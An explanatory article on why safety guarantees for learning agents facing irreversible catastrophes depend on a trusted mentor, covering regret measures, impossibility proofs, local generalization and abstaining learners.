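# Why guarantees against catastrophe in learning agents rely on a trusted mentor

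## Irreversible mistakes, catastrophe guarantees and the mentor

A learning agent is a computer program that improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results. Theorists have proved many theorems about how fast such agents can learn, but nearly all of these theorems assume that the agent can recover from any error. In a smaller body of work, most of it from 2019 onwards, researchers drop that assumption and look for agents that learn while making very few permanent errors, counting from the first step. A catastrophe guarantee is a proved bound on the total number, or the total probability, of such errors over the agent's whole run. Most known guarantees depend on a mentor, a person or trusted program that the agent can ask for help.

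In this literature, a catastrophe is an error whose harm nobody can undo or make up for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the term to harms of different scales, including a serious medical error, a wrecked robotic vehicle and an attack on critical infrastructure.

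### Acting, learning and regret

Most of the theorems model the agent's situation as some version of a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state (for a delivery robot, this might be its position, battery charge and sensor readings) and chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent does not know those probabilities when it starts.

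A policy is a rule that maps situations, or whole histories, to actions. The horizon, T, is the number of steps that count towards the agent's score. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and a comparison policy's score over those T steps. In ordinary learning theory the comparison is usually with the best possible policy, while most catastrophe guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. In both cases the steps taken before the agent has learned much still count, so finding an excellent policy later doesn't undo the harm of wrecking the equipment early on.

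A trap is a state that, once entered, permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. In the starting state, action a earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing. Action b moves the agent to the other state, where every action earns 0 forever. An agent that tries b at step ten of a million ends with a regret of about 999,990. Before its first action, the agent cannot distinguish this world from one in which a and b are swapped, so trial and error alone cannot support a guarantee.

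### How ordinary guarantees leave room for disaster

Ordinary theorems mostly assume that there are no traps. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that fits its data so far. Actions that it has hardly tried therefore look attractive. When one of them turns out badly, the agent uses the new data to correct its estimate and moves on.

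The harm from such a mistake depends on the diameter D of the environment, which is the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. With S states and A actions, total regret after T steps is at most about D·S·√(A·T), up to a logarithmic factor. A single trap makes D infinite, because no route leads out of it, and the bound then no longer limits regret. Auer and colleagues remark that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound, since exploration can take the agent into a bad part of the environment from which it must return.

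An environment is ergodic if every state can be reached from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) paraphrased this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical condition although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot recover on its own.

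Researchers still make this assumption, even in work on safety. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study agents that must keep a safety score above a threshold on average. They assume a slightly looser form of reachability, in which the agent may permanently leave some states but all the others must be reachable from one another. Their bound on the total shortfall in safety grows like T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total is a sum of signed differences, so a very safe step can cancel an unsafe one, which is reasonable for wear on a motor but makes no sense for a fatal accident.

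Resets are the other common device. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the run into episodes of H steps and add up the regret of each episode, measured from its own starting state. Since no step earns more than 1, even the worst episode adds at most H to the total before the next one begins. Video games and simulators can be restarted this way, but a surgical operation can't.

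A less visible loophole is that some definitions of optimality require only that the agent do as well as possible from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap then counts as acting optimally, because even the best policy would do no better from there.

Simulations suggest how much these assumptions matter. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table and placed the targets closer and closer to the edge. Without resets, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With resets, it stayed at zero. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm could now retrieve them, and the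 share fell to zero even without resets. The task was equally difficult in both versions, so the difference came from whether the error was permanent.

### Average loss and total risk

Even without resets or reachability, the usual target, sublinear regret, is too weak when regret counts catastrophes. Sublinear regret means that the total may grow, but more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average per step goes to zero. Suppose an agent runs for 1,000,000 steps with a 0.001 chance of catastrophe at each. The average loss is small, but the agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through the first thousand steps and less than a 1 in 10^434 chance of getting through all million. To finish without a catastrophe 99 times in 100, it would need an average risk per step of about one in a hundred million.

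In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues write μ for the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at a given step, provided that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these numbers. The steps don't need to be independent, because each number is already conditional on survival so far. Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret, which means that total regret, and not only the average, goes to zero as the horizon T grows. The table compares three ways the sum of the per-step risks might depend on T, with the risk spread evenly over the run.

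| Sum of per-step risks | Risk per step at T = 1,000,000 | Chance of no catastrophe at T = 1,000,000 | The same chance as T grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T (sublinear) | 0.001 | less than 1 in 10^434 | goes to 0 |
| 1 (constant) | 0.000001 | about 37% | stays near 37% |
| 1/T^(1/3) (subconstant) | 0.00000001 | about 99% | goes to 1 |

In the √T row, the average risk per step goes to zero, as a sublinear guarantee ensures, but ruin still becomes certain.

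Subconstant regret means that the total risk accumulated by the end of a run shrinks as the run length T grows, so it is lower for a run of a billion steps than for a run of a million. Risk still adds up during each run. The final total can be lower for longer runs because the designer fixes T in advance and sets the agent's caution to match, making an agent with a longer run ahead more careful from its first step.

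Sublinear regret is still a strong guarantee when it counts all the reward lost to a catastrophe. If the agent and the comparison policy each follow their own path, and only the agent falls into a trap, it loses reward at every later step. Regret that grows more slowly than T therefore leaves little room for early traps. A catastrophe can reduce reward by at most about T, so if the total risk of catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, the expected loss eventually falls below any fixed fraction of T. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on regret in catastrophe risk.

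### The mentor protocol

An agent that is not allowed to learn by experiment which actions are fatal must get that information from another source. Most of these theorems share a setting in which each step works as follows.

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It decides whether to query the mentor.
3. If it queries, it sees the action that the mentor would choose in this state.
4. It acts.

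The agent gets the mentor's answer before it acts. In standard online prediction, it learns the correct answer only afterward, which is too late when the error is permanent. Some versions merge the last two steps. In Kosoy's model, for example, the agent delegates the move and the mentor acts in its place. The two papers by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent never observes μ, on the grounds that in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Queries are then the agent's only source of feedback.

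The theorems are meant to guarantee both that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor, meaning its regret against the mentor is small, and that its query rate goes to zero as T grows. Either is trivial to achieve alone. An agent that asks at every step is exactly as safe as its mentor but never becomes self-sufficient, and an agent that never asks has a query rate of zero but can only guess. The total number of questions can still grow as the query rate falls. For example, an agent that asks √T times asks 1,000 questions in a million steps and about 31,600 in a billion.

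A guarantee that an agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor is worth little if the mentor is careless. It also assumes that someone is available to answer the agent's requests for help. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows.

For queries to become rare, the agent must save them for unfamiliar states, where neither its prior beliefs nor the answers it already has determine which actions are safe. It must therefore draw conclusions about actions it has never taken, and the proofs justify those conclusions in two different ways.

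### The prior-based route

An agent on the prior-based route starts with a weighted set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. After every observation it applies Bayes' rule, which makes each world-model's new weight proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to what just happened. The agent can therefore anticipate a disaster it has never experienced, as long as a hypothesis that predicts the disaster keeps appreciable weight. The proofs require the true world-model to be in the set with a positive starting weight. That weight can be tiny, but if it is zero, no evidence can ever raise it. Kosoy works with a finite list of hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows any countable set, and suggests one broad enough to cover almost any environment whose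 probabilities a computer could approximate. It is hard to object that a set that large may omit the truth, but nobody can carry out the Bayesian update over it in general, and Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an idealization.

### The regularity-based route

The regularity-based route does without world-models. It assumes that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and it measures similarity as a distance between states. In the form that Plaut and colleagues introduced in 2024, under the name of local generalization, the assumption is that some constant L satisfies, for every pair of states s and s′,

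|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here π^m is the mentor's policy and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states. The two terms on the left are chances of avoiding catastrophe in the agent's current state s, one with the action the mentor would choose in s and the other with the action the mentor chose in s′. Reusing the mentor's action from s′ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the states. If L is 0.2 and the states are 0.05 apart, the chance falls by at most 0.01. If they are 5 apart, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything about the safety of the reused action.

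The inequality requires only that an action borrowed from a similar state do little harm, so the mentor may act differently in similar states. The agent needs to compute the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state in which it has already asked the mentor, but it does not need to know L. This works even if no state ever occurs twice.

Whether the inequality holds depends on what the distance measures. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm would normally mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing the spots by size alone could break the inequality, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. Their proof assumes that the agent computes these distances without error. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody yet knows how to build.

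## Why trial and error alone cannot guarantee safety

An agent with no mentor and no advance information about its world can learn what an action does only by taking it. Two very small example worlds are enough to prove that no learning rule makes trial and error safe when one of the available actions is fatal and nothing distinguishes it from the safe ones.

### Two worlds with the labels swapped

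Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described a problem in which an agent's first output sends it either to heaven, where it receives full reward forever, or to hell, where it receives none. Plaut and colleagues call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent starts with two actions, a and b, neither of which gives an immediate reward. In world A, action a leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step whatever the agent does, and action b leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. World B is the same except that a leads to Hell and b to Heaven.

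No algorithm does well in both worlds, and the proof takes four steps.

1. Before its first action, the agent has seen exactly the same thing in both worlds. The probability p that it starts with a is therefore the same in both, even if the agent flips coins to decide.
2. In world A, the best policy takes a and earns 1 at each of the remaining T − 1 steps. The agent earns the same with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected regret is (1 − p)(T − 1).
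3. In world B, by the same reasoning, its expected regret is p(T − 1).
4. These two numbers add up to T − 1 whatever p is, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more.

Over a million steps, the agent therefore loses about half a million in at least one of the worlds. An agent that always starts with the same action loses everything in one world and nothing in the other. An agent that flips a fair coin has an even chance of ruin in each world, and no algorithm has a better worst case. More computing power or a better learning rule would not help, because the agent has to choose before it has any data.

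Kosoy's trap example, with its labels swapped in the same way, differs only in that the safe action leaves the agent in the starting state, so it can still fall into the trap later. Later mistakes can only add to the regret, so the calculation gives a minimum for the regret. Kosoy concludes that without further assumptions, sublinear regret is impossible even for a finite set of environments.

The worst-case loss grows with the number of actions. Suppose only one of k actions is safe, and there is one possible world for each choice of the safe action. The agent's expected regrets in the k worlds add up to (k − 1)(T − 1), so in at least one world its expected regret is at least (1 − 1/k)(T − 1). With ten actions, the chance of ruin in that world is at least 90%. Hutter's paper also has a problem in which only one of N outputs is correct and the agent starts without knowing which. Trial and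 error works there because a wrong output affects only the current step, so the agent can try the outputs one after another, make at most N − 1 errors, and be right from then on.

### Why similarity between states does not help

Similarity between states is not enough for an agent on the regularity-based route to recognize dangerous actions by itself. It only lets the agent apply what it knows about one state to another, so the agent must first get that knowledge somewhere. In the local generalization assumption of Plaut and colleagues, the knowledge is the mentor's answer in a nearby state, which an agent without a mentor does not have.

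Trial and error still cannot guarantee safety under a stronger assumption, that for every action, not only the mentor's, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between states. If this holds in one world, it also holds in the world where actions a and b are swapped everywhere, because the condition applies to each action separately. Even if the agent knew the exact distance between any two states, both worlds would fit everything it knew. It can apply the result of an experiment to nearby states, but the experiment itself could cause a catastrophe.

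Surviving an action once does not show that it is safe everywhere. If the agent takes action a in some state and comes to no harm, it can reuse a in nearby states. But at a distance of 1/L or more, the assumption allows the chance of avoiding catastrophe to drop from 1 to 0, so a may be fatal there. Suppose the agent must act in ten regions that far apart, and in each region either of its two actions could be the fatal one. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible worlds. The agent's chance of survival averaged over all of them is 1 in 1,024, so in at least one world its chance is no better than that.

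Similarity is enough when every error is recoverable. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis by Ortner and Ryabko of worlds with infinitely many states, which assumes both recoverability and a form of smoothness much like local generalization. Its regret bound grows with T at the same rate as the one Plaut and colleagues later proved for worlds with traps. Both proofs rely on similarity, but the later one uses a mentor instead of assuming recoverability.

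### Agents that must try everything

In the two-world argument, the agent may avoid catastrophe by luck. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues rules this out for any agent that is certain to eventually act optimally in every environment it might face.

The theorem uses two definitions from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V^π(h) be the value of policy π after the history h. This is the reward the policy can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V\*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history. In the version that Cohen and colleagues use, an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate as closely as one likes, the gap

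V\*(h) − V^π(h)

goes to zero with probability 1 as the history grows longer. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

The theorem also requires the true environment to satisfy the No Heaven Assumption, which rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1. Such a value would mean near-maximal reward forever. The agent may still receive the maximum reward on infinitely many separate steps. Without this assumption, an agent already receiving the maximum reward could stop exploring without losing any reward.

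From this assumption, Cohen and colleagues derive the Try Everything Lemma. If a recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring, then for any fixed-length procedure that a computer could follow, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out that procedure from that kind of situation infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction and is simplest for a procedure of a single action.

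1. Suppose that the agent tries the action seven times and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth attempt and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. A computer can simulate this environment if it can simulate the true one, so it is among those in which the agent must approach optimality.
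3. The eighth attempt never comes. The agent therefore sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second environment, each time the situation recurs, one more attempt would have a value of 1. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap does not go to zero, which contradicts the claim that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

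The same reasoning applies to any other finite number of attempts, and it extends to longer procedures by induction. If an agent completes the first four steps of a five-step procedure infinitely often, it is one step away from a possible heaven each time, so it must eventually take the fifth step.

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed procedure would cause the event with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent keeps carrying out that procedure. The chance that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this is less than 0.005% after 10,000 attempts. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, as the theorem states.

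Cohen and colleagues apply this to the destruction of the agent. They leave destruction undefined because the proof works for any definition, but suggest it could mean that all later rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

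The term "incapacitated" is stronger than the mathematics supports. Destruction could also become inaccessible because the danger has gone, for example if somebody has fenced off a cliff. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, under a narrow definition of destruction, it could become inaccessible for obscure reasons unrelated to incapacity. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent might operate for a very long time before destruction becomes inaccessible. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may remain in situations too rare to take up any fixed share of the agent's time.

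Cohen and colleagues simulated three agents designed for asymptotic optimality on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Over 20 runs, the agents explored until they fell into the traps, which happened early.

The theorem does not apply to agents that are not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward under its prior. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that step never coming. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the start, testing action 1 once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, another test would lower the expected value to about 0.455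 at most. The agent then takes action 0 forever, even though action 1 may start giving the higher reward at the next step.

Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable given their theorem. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

### What the two results rule out

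The two-world argument applies to any set of environments that contains both world A and world B. No algorithm can have sublinear regret in every environment in such a set without information from outside its own trials. That information must also be very reliable. If an agent follows a hint that is right 99 times in 100, its expected regret in each world is 0.01(T − 1), which still grows linearly with T. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is narrower because it covers only agents that approach optimality in every computable environment.

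Neither result shows that an agent will fail in its actual environment. A program that always starts with action a has no regret in world A, but its designers could not have known beforehand that it would do well.

Neither result shows that every agent must come to harm. Suppose the start state in the Heaven or Hell problem also offered a third action, waiting, which gave no reward and left the state unchanged. An agent that waited forever would never enter Hell, but its regret would be T (or T − 1 if no action earns a reward on the first step), the same as if it had entered Hell. An agent can therefore be safe without a mentor where inaction is safe, and safe default actions and informative priors can partly replace a mentor.

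### How recoverability assumptions and weaker measures hide the problem

Of the many published guarantees that seem to contradict the two-world argument, some assume that the agent can recover from every error, and others measure regret in a way that gives little weight to a fatal one.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) state the first kind of assumption explicitly in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. They compare an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best. An environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values, measured from the moment of the switch, goes to zero as the switch happens later. World A is not recoverable because after action b the value is 0 whatever the agent does next. They prove that in recoverable environments, under mild conditions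 on discounting, an agent has sublinear regret if its expected value gap goes to zero. They call the assumption unavoidable because traps otherwise make worst-case regret linear.

Because the definition covers the worst possible policy, a single permanent error that the agent could still make at any time is enough to violate it. The definition is therefore not met on any road or in any operating theatre. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that in an environment with traps, their kind of optimality requires the agent to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

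The same assumption appears in the theory of repeated games. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a player who chooses an action in each round and an adversary who sets the losses. The adversary can pick an action that the player might choose first, then set the loss in every later round to 1 if the player did choose it first and 0 otherwise. If the player chooses that action first with probability p, its expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while playing any other action throughout would have given zero loss. Arora and colleagues show that the player can do much better if the losses depend only on its last m actions, which rules out such a permanent trap. If the player repeats each choice for a batch of rounds, its regret against the best fixed action grows like T^(2/3).

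Resets achieve the same thing by physically restoring the environment. In some episodic theorems, however, only the calculation restarts, not the environment. Kosoy describes a version that compares the agent's result in each episode with what the best policy would achieve from wherever the earlier episodes left the agent. A trap entered in the first episode is then part of the starting conditions for the second. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind, over broad enough sets of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

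Other measures make the same allowance at every step. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, He, Zhou and Gu (2020) measure regret by adding up the gaps between the best achievable value and the agent's value, both measured from the state the agent has reached. In Hell, both values are zero, so the agent adds no further regret. He and colleagues say that an agent may get stuck in bad states early on and that low regret does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning without restarts.

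The standard definition of regret in repeated games has a similar flaw. It compares the player's action in each round with an alternative but keeps the player's earlier actions fixed. In the game that Arora and colleagues use for their proof, the player's standard regret is zero because every action incurs the same loss after the first round. They point out that a player could even keep its regret low by provoking the adversary into punishing all actions equally, which makes the alternatives look as bad as the player's own choices.

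These measures are a reasonable way to grade a learner, but not to judge whether it is safe. Hutter proposed counting the fatal choice in his heaven-and-hell problem as one wrong decision. He thought this was fairer because one should not blame somebody too much for a mistake that the available information could not have prevented. But a patient needs to know how likely a surgical robot is to make a fatal choice, whether or not anyone could blame it.

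The table applies five measures to an agent that chooses Hell at the first of a million steps.

| How the loss is measured | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Against the best policy, run separately from the same start | 999,999 |
| In episodes of 1,000 steps, each starting from wherever the agent is | 999 |
| By discounted value from the agent's own states, with a discount factor of 0.99 | 99 |
| By the number of wrong decisions | 1 |
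| Against another action at each step, with the agent's past left unchanged | 0 |

If the run were a thousand times longer, the loss in the top row would grow about a thousandfold, while the losses in the other four rows would stay the same. An agent that went straight to Hell therefore has sublinear regret by each of those four measures.

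## Why a mentor who is rarely asked is not enough

An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking one question of a mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven. But most agents keep meeting new states. If an agent can learn nothing about these from the mentor's earlier answers, it must either keep asking for as long as it runs or start guessing. Plaut and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that such guessing can make catastrophe almost certain, even when the mentor is perfect and local generalization holds.

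### A hidden bit in every section

In the example behind the proof, the state at each step is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. For each section, a coin flip hidden from the agent decides in advance which action is safe. The safe action never causes a catastrophe, and the mentor always chooses it. The probability that the other action causes one is L times the distance from the state to the nearest edge of the section, so it is zero at the edges and highest in the middle, where it reaches L/(2f).

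This is the most harm possible under local generalization. Any state in which the mentor acts differently lies beyond an edge of the current section, so copying the mentor's action from there does harm of at most L times the distance between the two states. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the bit in one section does not constrain the bit in the next, so the agent learns nothing about any other section by asking about one.

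Suppose that L = 1, the run lasts 1,000,000 steps, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions.

1. The questions reach at most 1,000 sections, so there are at least 9,000 in which the agent never asks.
2. About 90% of the steps fall in those 9,000 sections. The agent has to guess there and is wrong half the time, so it errs on about 45% of all steps, or 450,000.
3. A random state lies, on average, a quarter of a section's width from the nearest edge. The average error therefore carries a 0.000025 chance of catastrophe.
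4. The risks from 450,000 such errors add up to 11.25. When many small risks add up to r, the chance of surviving them all is about e^−r, which here is e^−11.25, or about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor would survive the same run with certainty.

Surviving gives the agent almost no evidence that its guess was right. Each section comes up about 100 times, and taking the wrong action every time leads to catastrophe in only about one in 400 runs. Plaut and colleagues add that knowing L and the entire sequence of states in advance would not help the agent.

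### Matching the number of sections to the number of questions

An agent with 10,000 questions could ask once in every section of this world, and would then be as safe as its mentor while asking on only 1% of steps. To show that every agent that asks rarely can fail, the proof has to fix the number of questions first and then choose the number of sections. The table shows how the number of sections matters for an agent that spreads 1,000 questions over a million steps as well as it can, with L = 1.

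| Sections | Share of steps with an error | Average risk per error | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.00025 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 0.000125 | about 3 in 100 trillion |
| 10,000 | 45% | 0.000025 | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 100,000 | 49.5% | 0.0000025 | about 29% |
| 1,000,000 | about 50% | 0.00000025 | about 88% |

If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them, and if there are too many, every state is close to an edge, so wrong actions do little harm. With as many sections as steps, even an agent that always takes the wrong action and always faces the greatest possible risk survives with probability e^(−L/2), or about 61% for L = 1.

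The number of sections must therefore grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. This is possible whenever the number of questions is sublinear in T, and Plaut and colleagues use roughly the square root of the product of T and the number of questions. In a run of a million steps, an agent that asks √T questions has about 32,000 sections and a survival chance of about 2%. In a run of a billion steps, its chance is about 1 in 4 billion.

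These are averages over all settings of the hidden bits, so for any given agent at least one setting is no better than the average. The theorem follows, that for any algorithm with sublinear queries, worst-case expected regret goes to 1 as T grows. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so its maximum is 1. The result also covers agents whose queries are sublinear only on average. If an agent averages 1,000 questions in a million steps, a hard limit of about 32,000 would affect at most 3.2% of runs, and the theorem applies to the limited agent.

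In the published version, Plaut and colleagues summarize the result as a choice. The agent either queries the mentor at a linear rate, meaning on a fixed share of steps however long the run, or faces near-certain catastrophe. Even a linear rate may not be safe. In some worlds of this kind, an agent that asks on 1% of steps has only about a 4% chance of survival, although that chance stops falling as the run gets longer.

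The theorem describes the worst case, in which the mentor's policy switches between the two actions thousands of times without any pattern, and the number of switches needed grows with the length of the run. A driving instructor would not behave like this. But a designer who wants the agent to ask few questions has to assume something about the mentor's policy as well as about the similarity of states.

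### Simple policies and fatal mistakes

Assuming only that the mentor's policy is simple does not work either. In a companion result, Plaut and colleagues drop the local generalization assumption and let the mentor follow a very simple rule, taking action 1 if the state lies inside a certain interval and action 0 otherwise. The agent knows the rule has this form but doesn't know where the interval is.

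Such a rule is easy to learn when errors are harmless and the right answer appears after every step. The learner can predict 1 only for states between the lowest and highest states for which the answer has been 1 so far. It then errs only when a new state lies inside the interval but outside that range. The first state inside the interval always causes an error. After that, if states are random, the k-th state inside the interval causes an error with probability at most 2/k, so the learner makes fewer than 28 errors on average in a million steps.

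Now suppose that any departure from the mentor's action is immediately fatal. Local generalization fails because two states on either side of the interval's edge can be arbitrarily close, yet the mentor's action in one is fatal in the other. Suppose also that the range is again divided into 10,000 sections, and the interval is one of them, chosen at random. An agent with 1,000 questions has at most a 10% chance of ever asking in the interval. If it never does, it can take action 0 wherever it has not asked, and die the first time a state falls in the interval. Or it can try action 1 in a section where it has not asked, but the chance that this section is the interval is at most 1 in 9,000. The probability of catastrophe is therefore about 90% or more. With 100,000 sections, it would be about 99%.

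Even if a learner can pick up a rule with 28 errors, that is too many when a single error can be catastrophic. The class of intervals stays the same as T grows, so the difficulty doesn't come from the mentor becoming more complicated. The same argument rules out relying on low VC dimension alone. VC dimension is a standard measure of how varied a class of rules is, and intervals have a VC dimension of only 2.

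### Carrying answers over to new states

Local generalization alone does not protect the agent in the world of hidden bits, nor does a simple policy class alone in the world of intervals. Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming both. Their algorithm makes few mistakes because the mentor's policy is simple, and it limits the harm from each mistake by asking the mentor in unfamiliar states. In their 2025 paper, they call local generalization vital because it lets the agent tell that a state is unfamiliar.

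A prior can also let an agent apply an answer from one state to another, but only if it treats the states as related. Suppose a Bayesian agent in the world of hidden bits gives equal weight to all 2^10,000 settings. After 1,000 answers, its belief about every other section is still 50–50. The agent would know that it was ignorant and could stay safe by asking in each new section, but it would need 10,000 questions in all. A prior that gave more weight to settings with long runs of the same bit would let the agent learn about many sections from one answer. If the true setting had no such runs, the agent would make confident but bad guesses.

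So even with a perfect mentor, the agent's designers have to assume something about how far an answer reaches.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

Learning theorists had already counted the questions a learner needs to ask if it must not make mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that must respond to each input by either predicting the output or saying "I don't know". The learner is given a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and it sees the true output each time it says "I don't know". A single wrong prediction fails the whole run. The aim is to bound how many times the learner says "I don't know", for any sequence of inputs.

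If the set of hypotheses is finite and the outputs are free of noise, the learner can keep a list of all hypotheses that fit what it has seen. When they agree about the current input, it gives their shared prediction, which must be right. When they disagree, it abstains, and the true output rules out at least one of them, so with |H| hypotheses it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar with n regular customers. One customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees who is in the bar and must predict whether there will be a fight. With 20 customers, there are over a million possible groups, and a learner that treated each group as a separate case might have to abstain on all of them. But there are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 abstentions are enough. The hypotheses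 let the learner apply the answer for one group to others it has never seen.

Even so, 379 is a lot for choosing among 380 hypotheses. The learner may need that many because it can't choose its inputs, and each one may separate only one hypothesis from the rest. If it could choose them, it might rule out half of the hypotheses each time and finish after about nine.

A learner that is allowed a few mistakes needs far fewer abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, proved that a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. With 1,000 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner predicts with the majority whenever fewer than √1,000, or about 32, of the remaining hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention rules out at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be only about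 31. If the learner makes its mistake, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and it can use the earlier method to finish without another. The total is at most 63 abstentions, compared with 999 when no mistake is allowed.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, made these counts more precise and found the exact worst case for thresholds. An example of a threshold is a bridge's unknown weight limit for lorries, which might be any one of 1,000 possible values. The table gives the numbers for both results.

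| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed, at most, for any 1,000 hypotheses | Mistakes and abstentions together, exact worst case for 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |

Most of the saving comes from permitting the first mistake, but an agent facing catastrophe cannot be allowed even one. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats the framework of Li and colleagues as this extreme case, in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one.

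The gap can be much wider than in the table. Sayedi and colleagues consider rules that give a positive answer for just one of 2^n possible inputs. A learner allowed one mistake never needs to abstain, because it can predict "negative" until it is wrong and then knows the rule. If it is allowed none, it might have to abstain 2^n − 1 times, over a million for n = 20. The hidden interval in the proof by Plaut and colleagues poses the same problem, with sections in place of inputs.

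### Who supplies the answer

The learner in these counts always finds out the true answer after saying "I don't know". Li and colleagues were mainly thinking of exploration, where an agent that doesn't know what an action does can try it and observe the result. When the action may be fatal, the answer has to come from someone who already knows it. Zhang and Chaudhuri suggest passing the cases on which the learner abstains, for instance in medical diagnosis or card fraud detection, to a human, who would in effect be a mentor.

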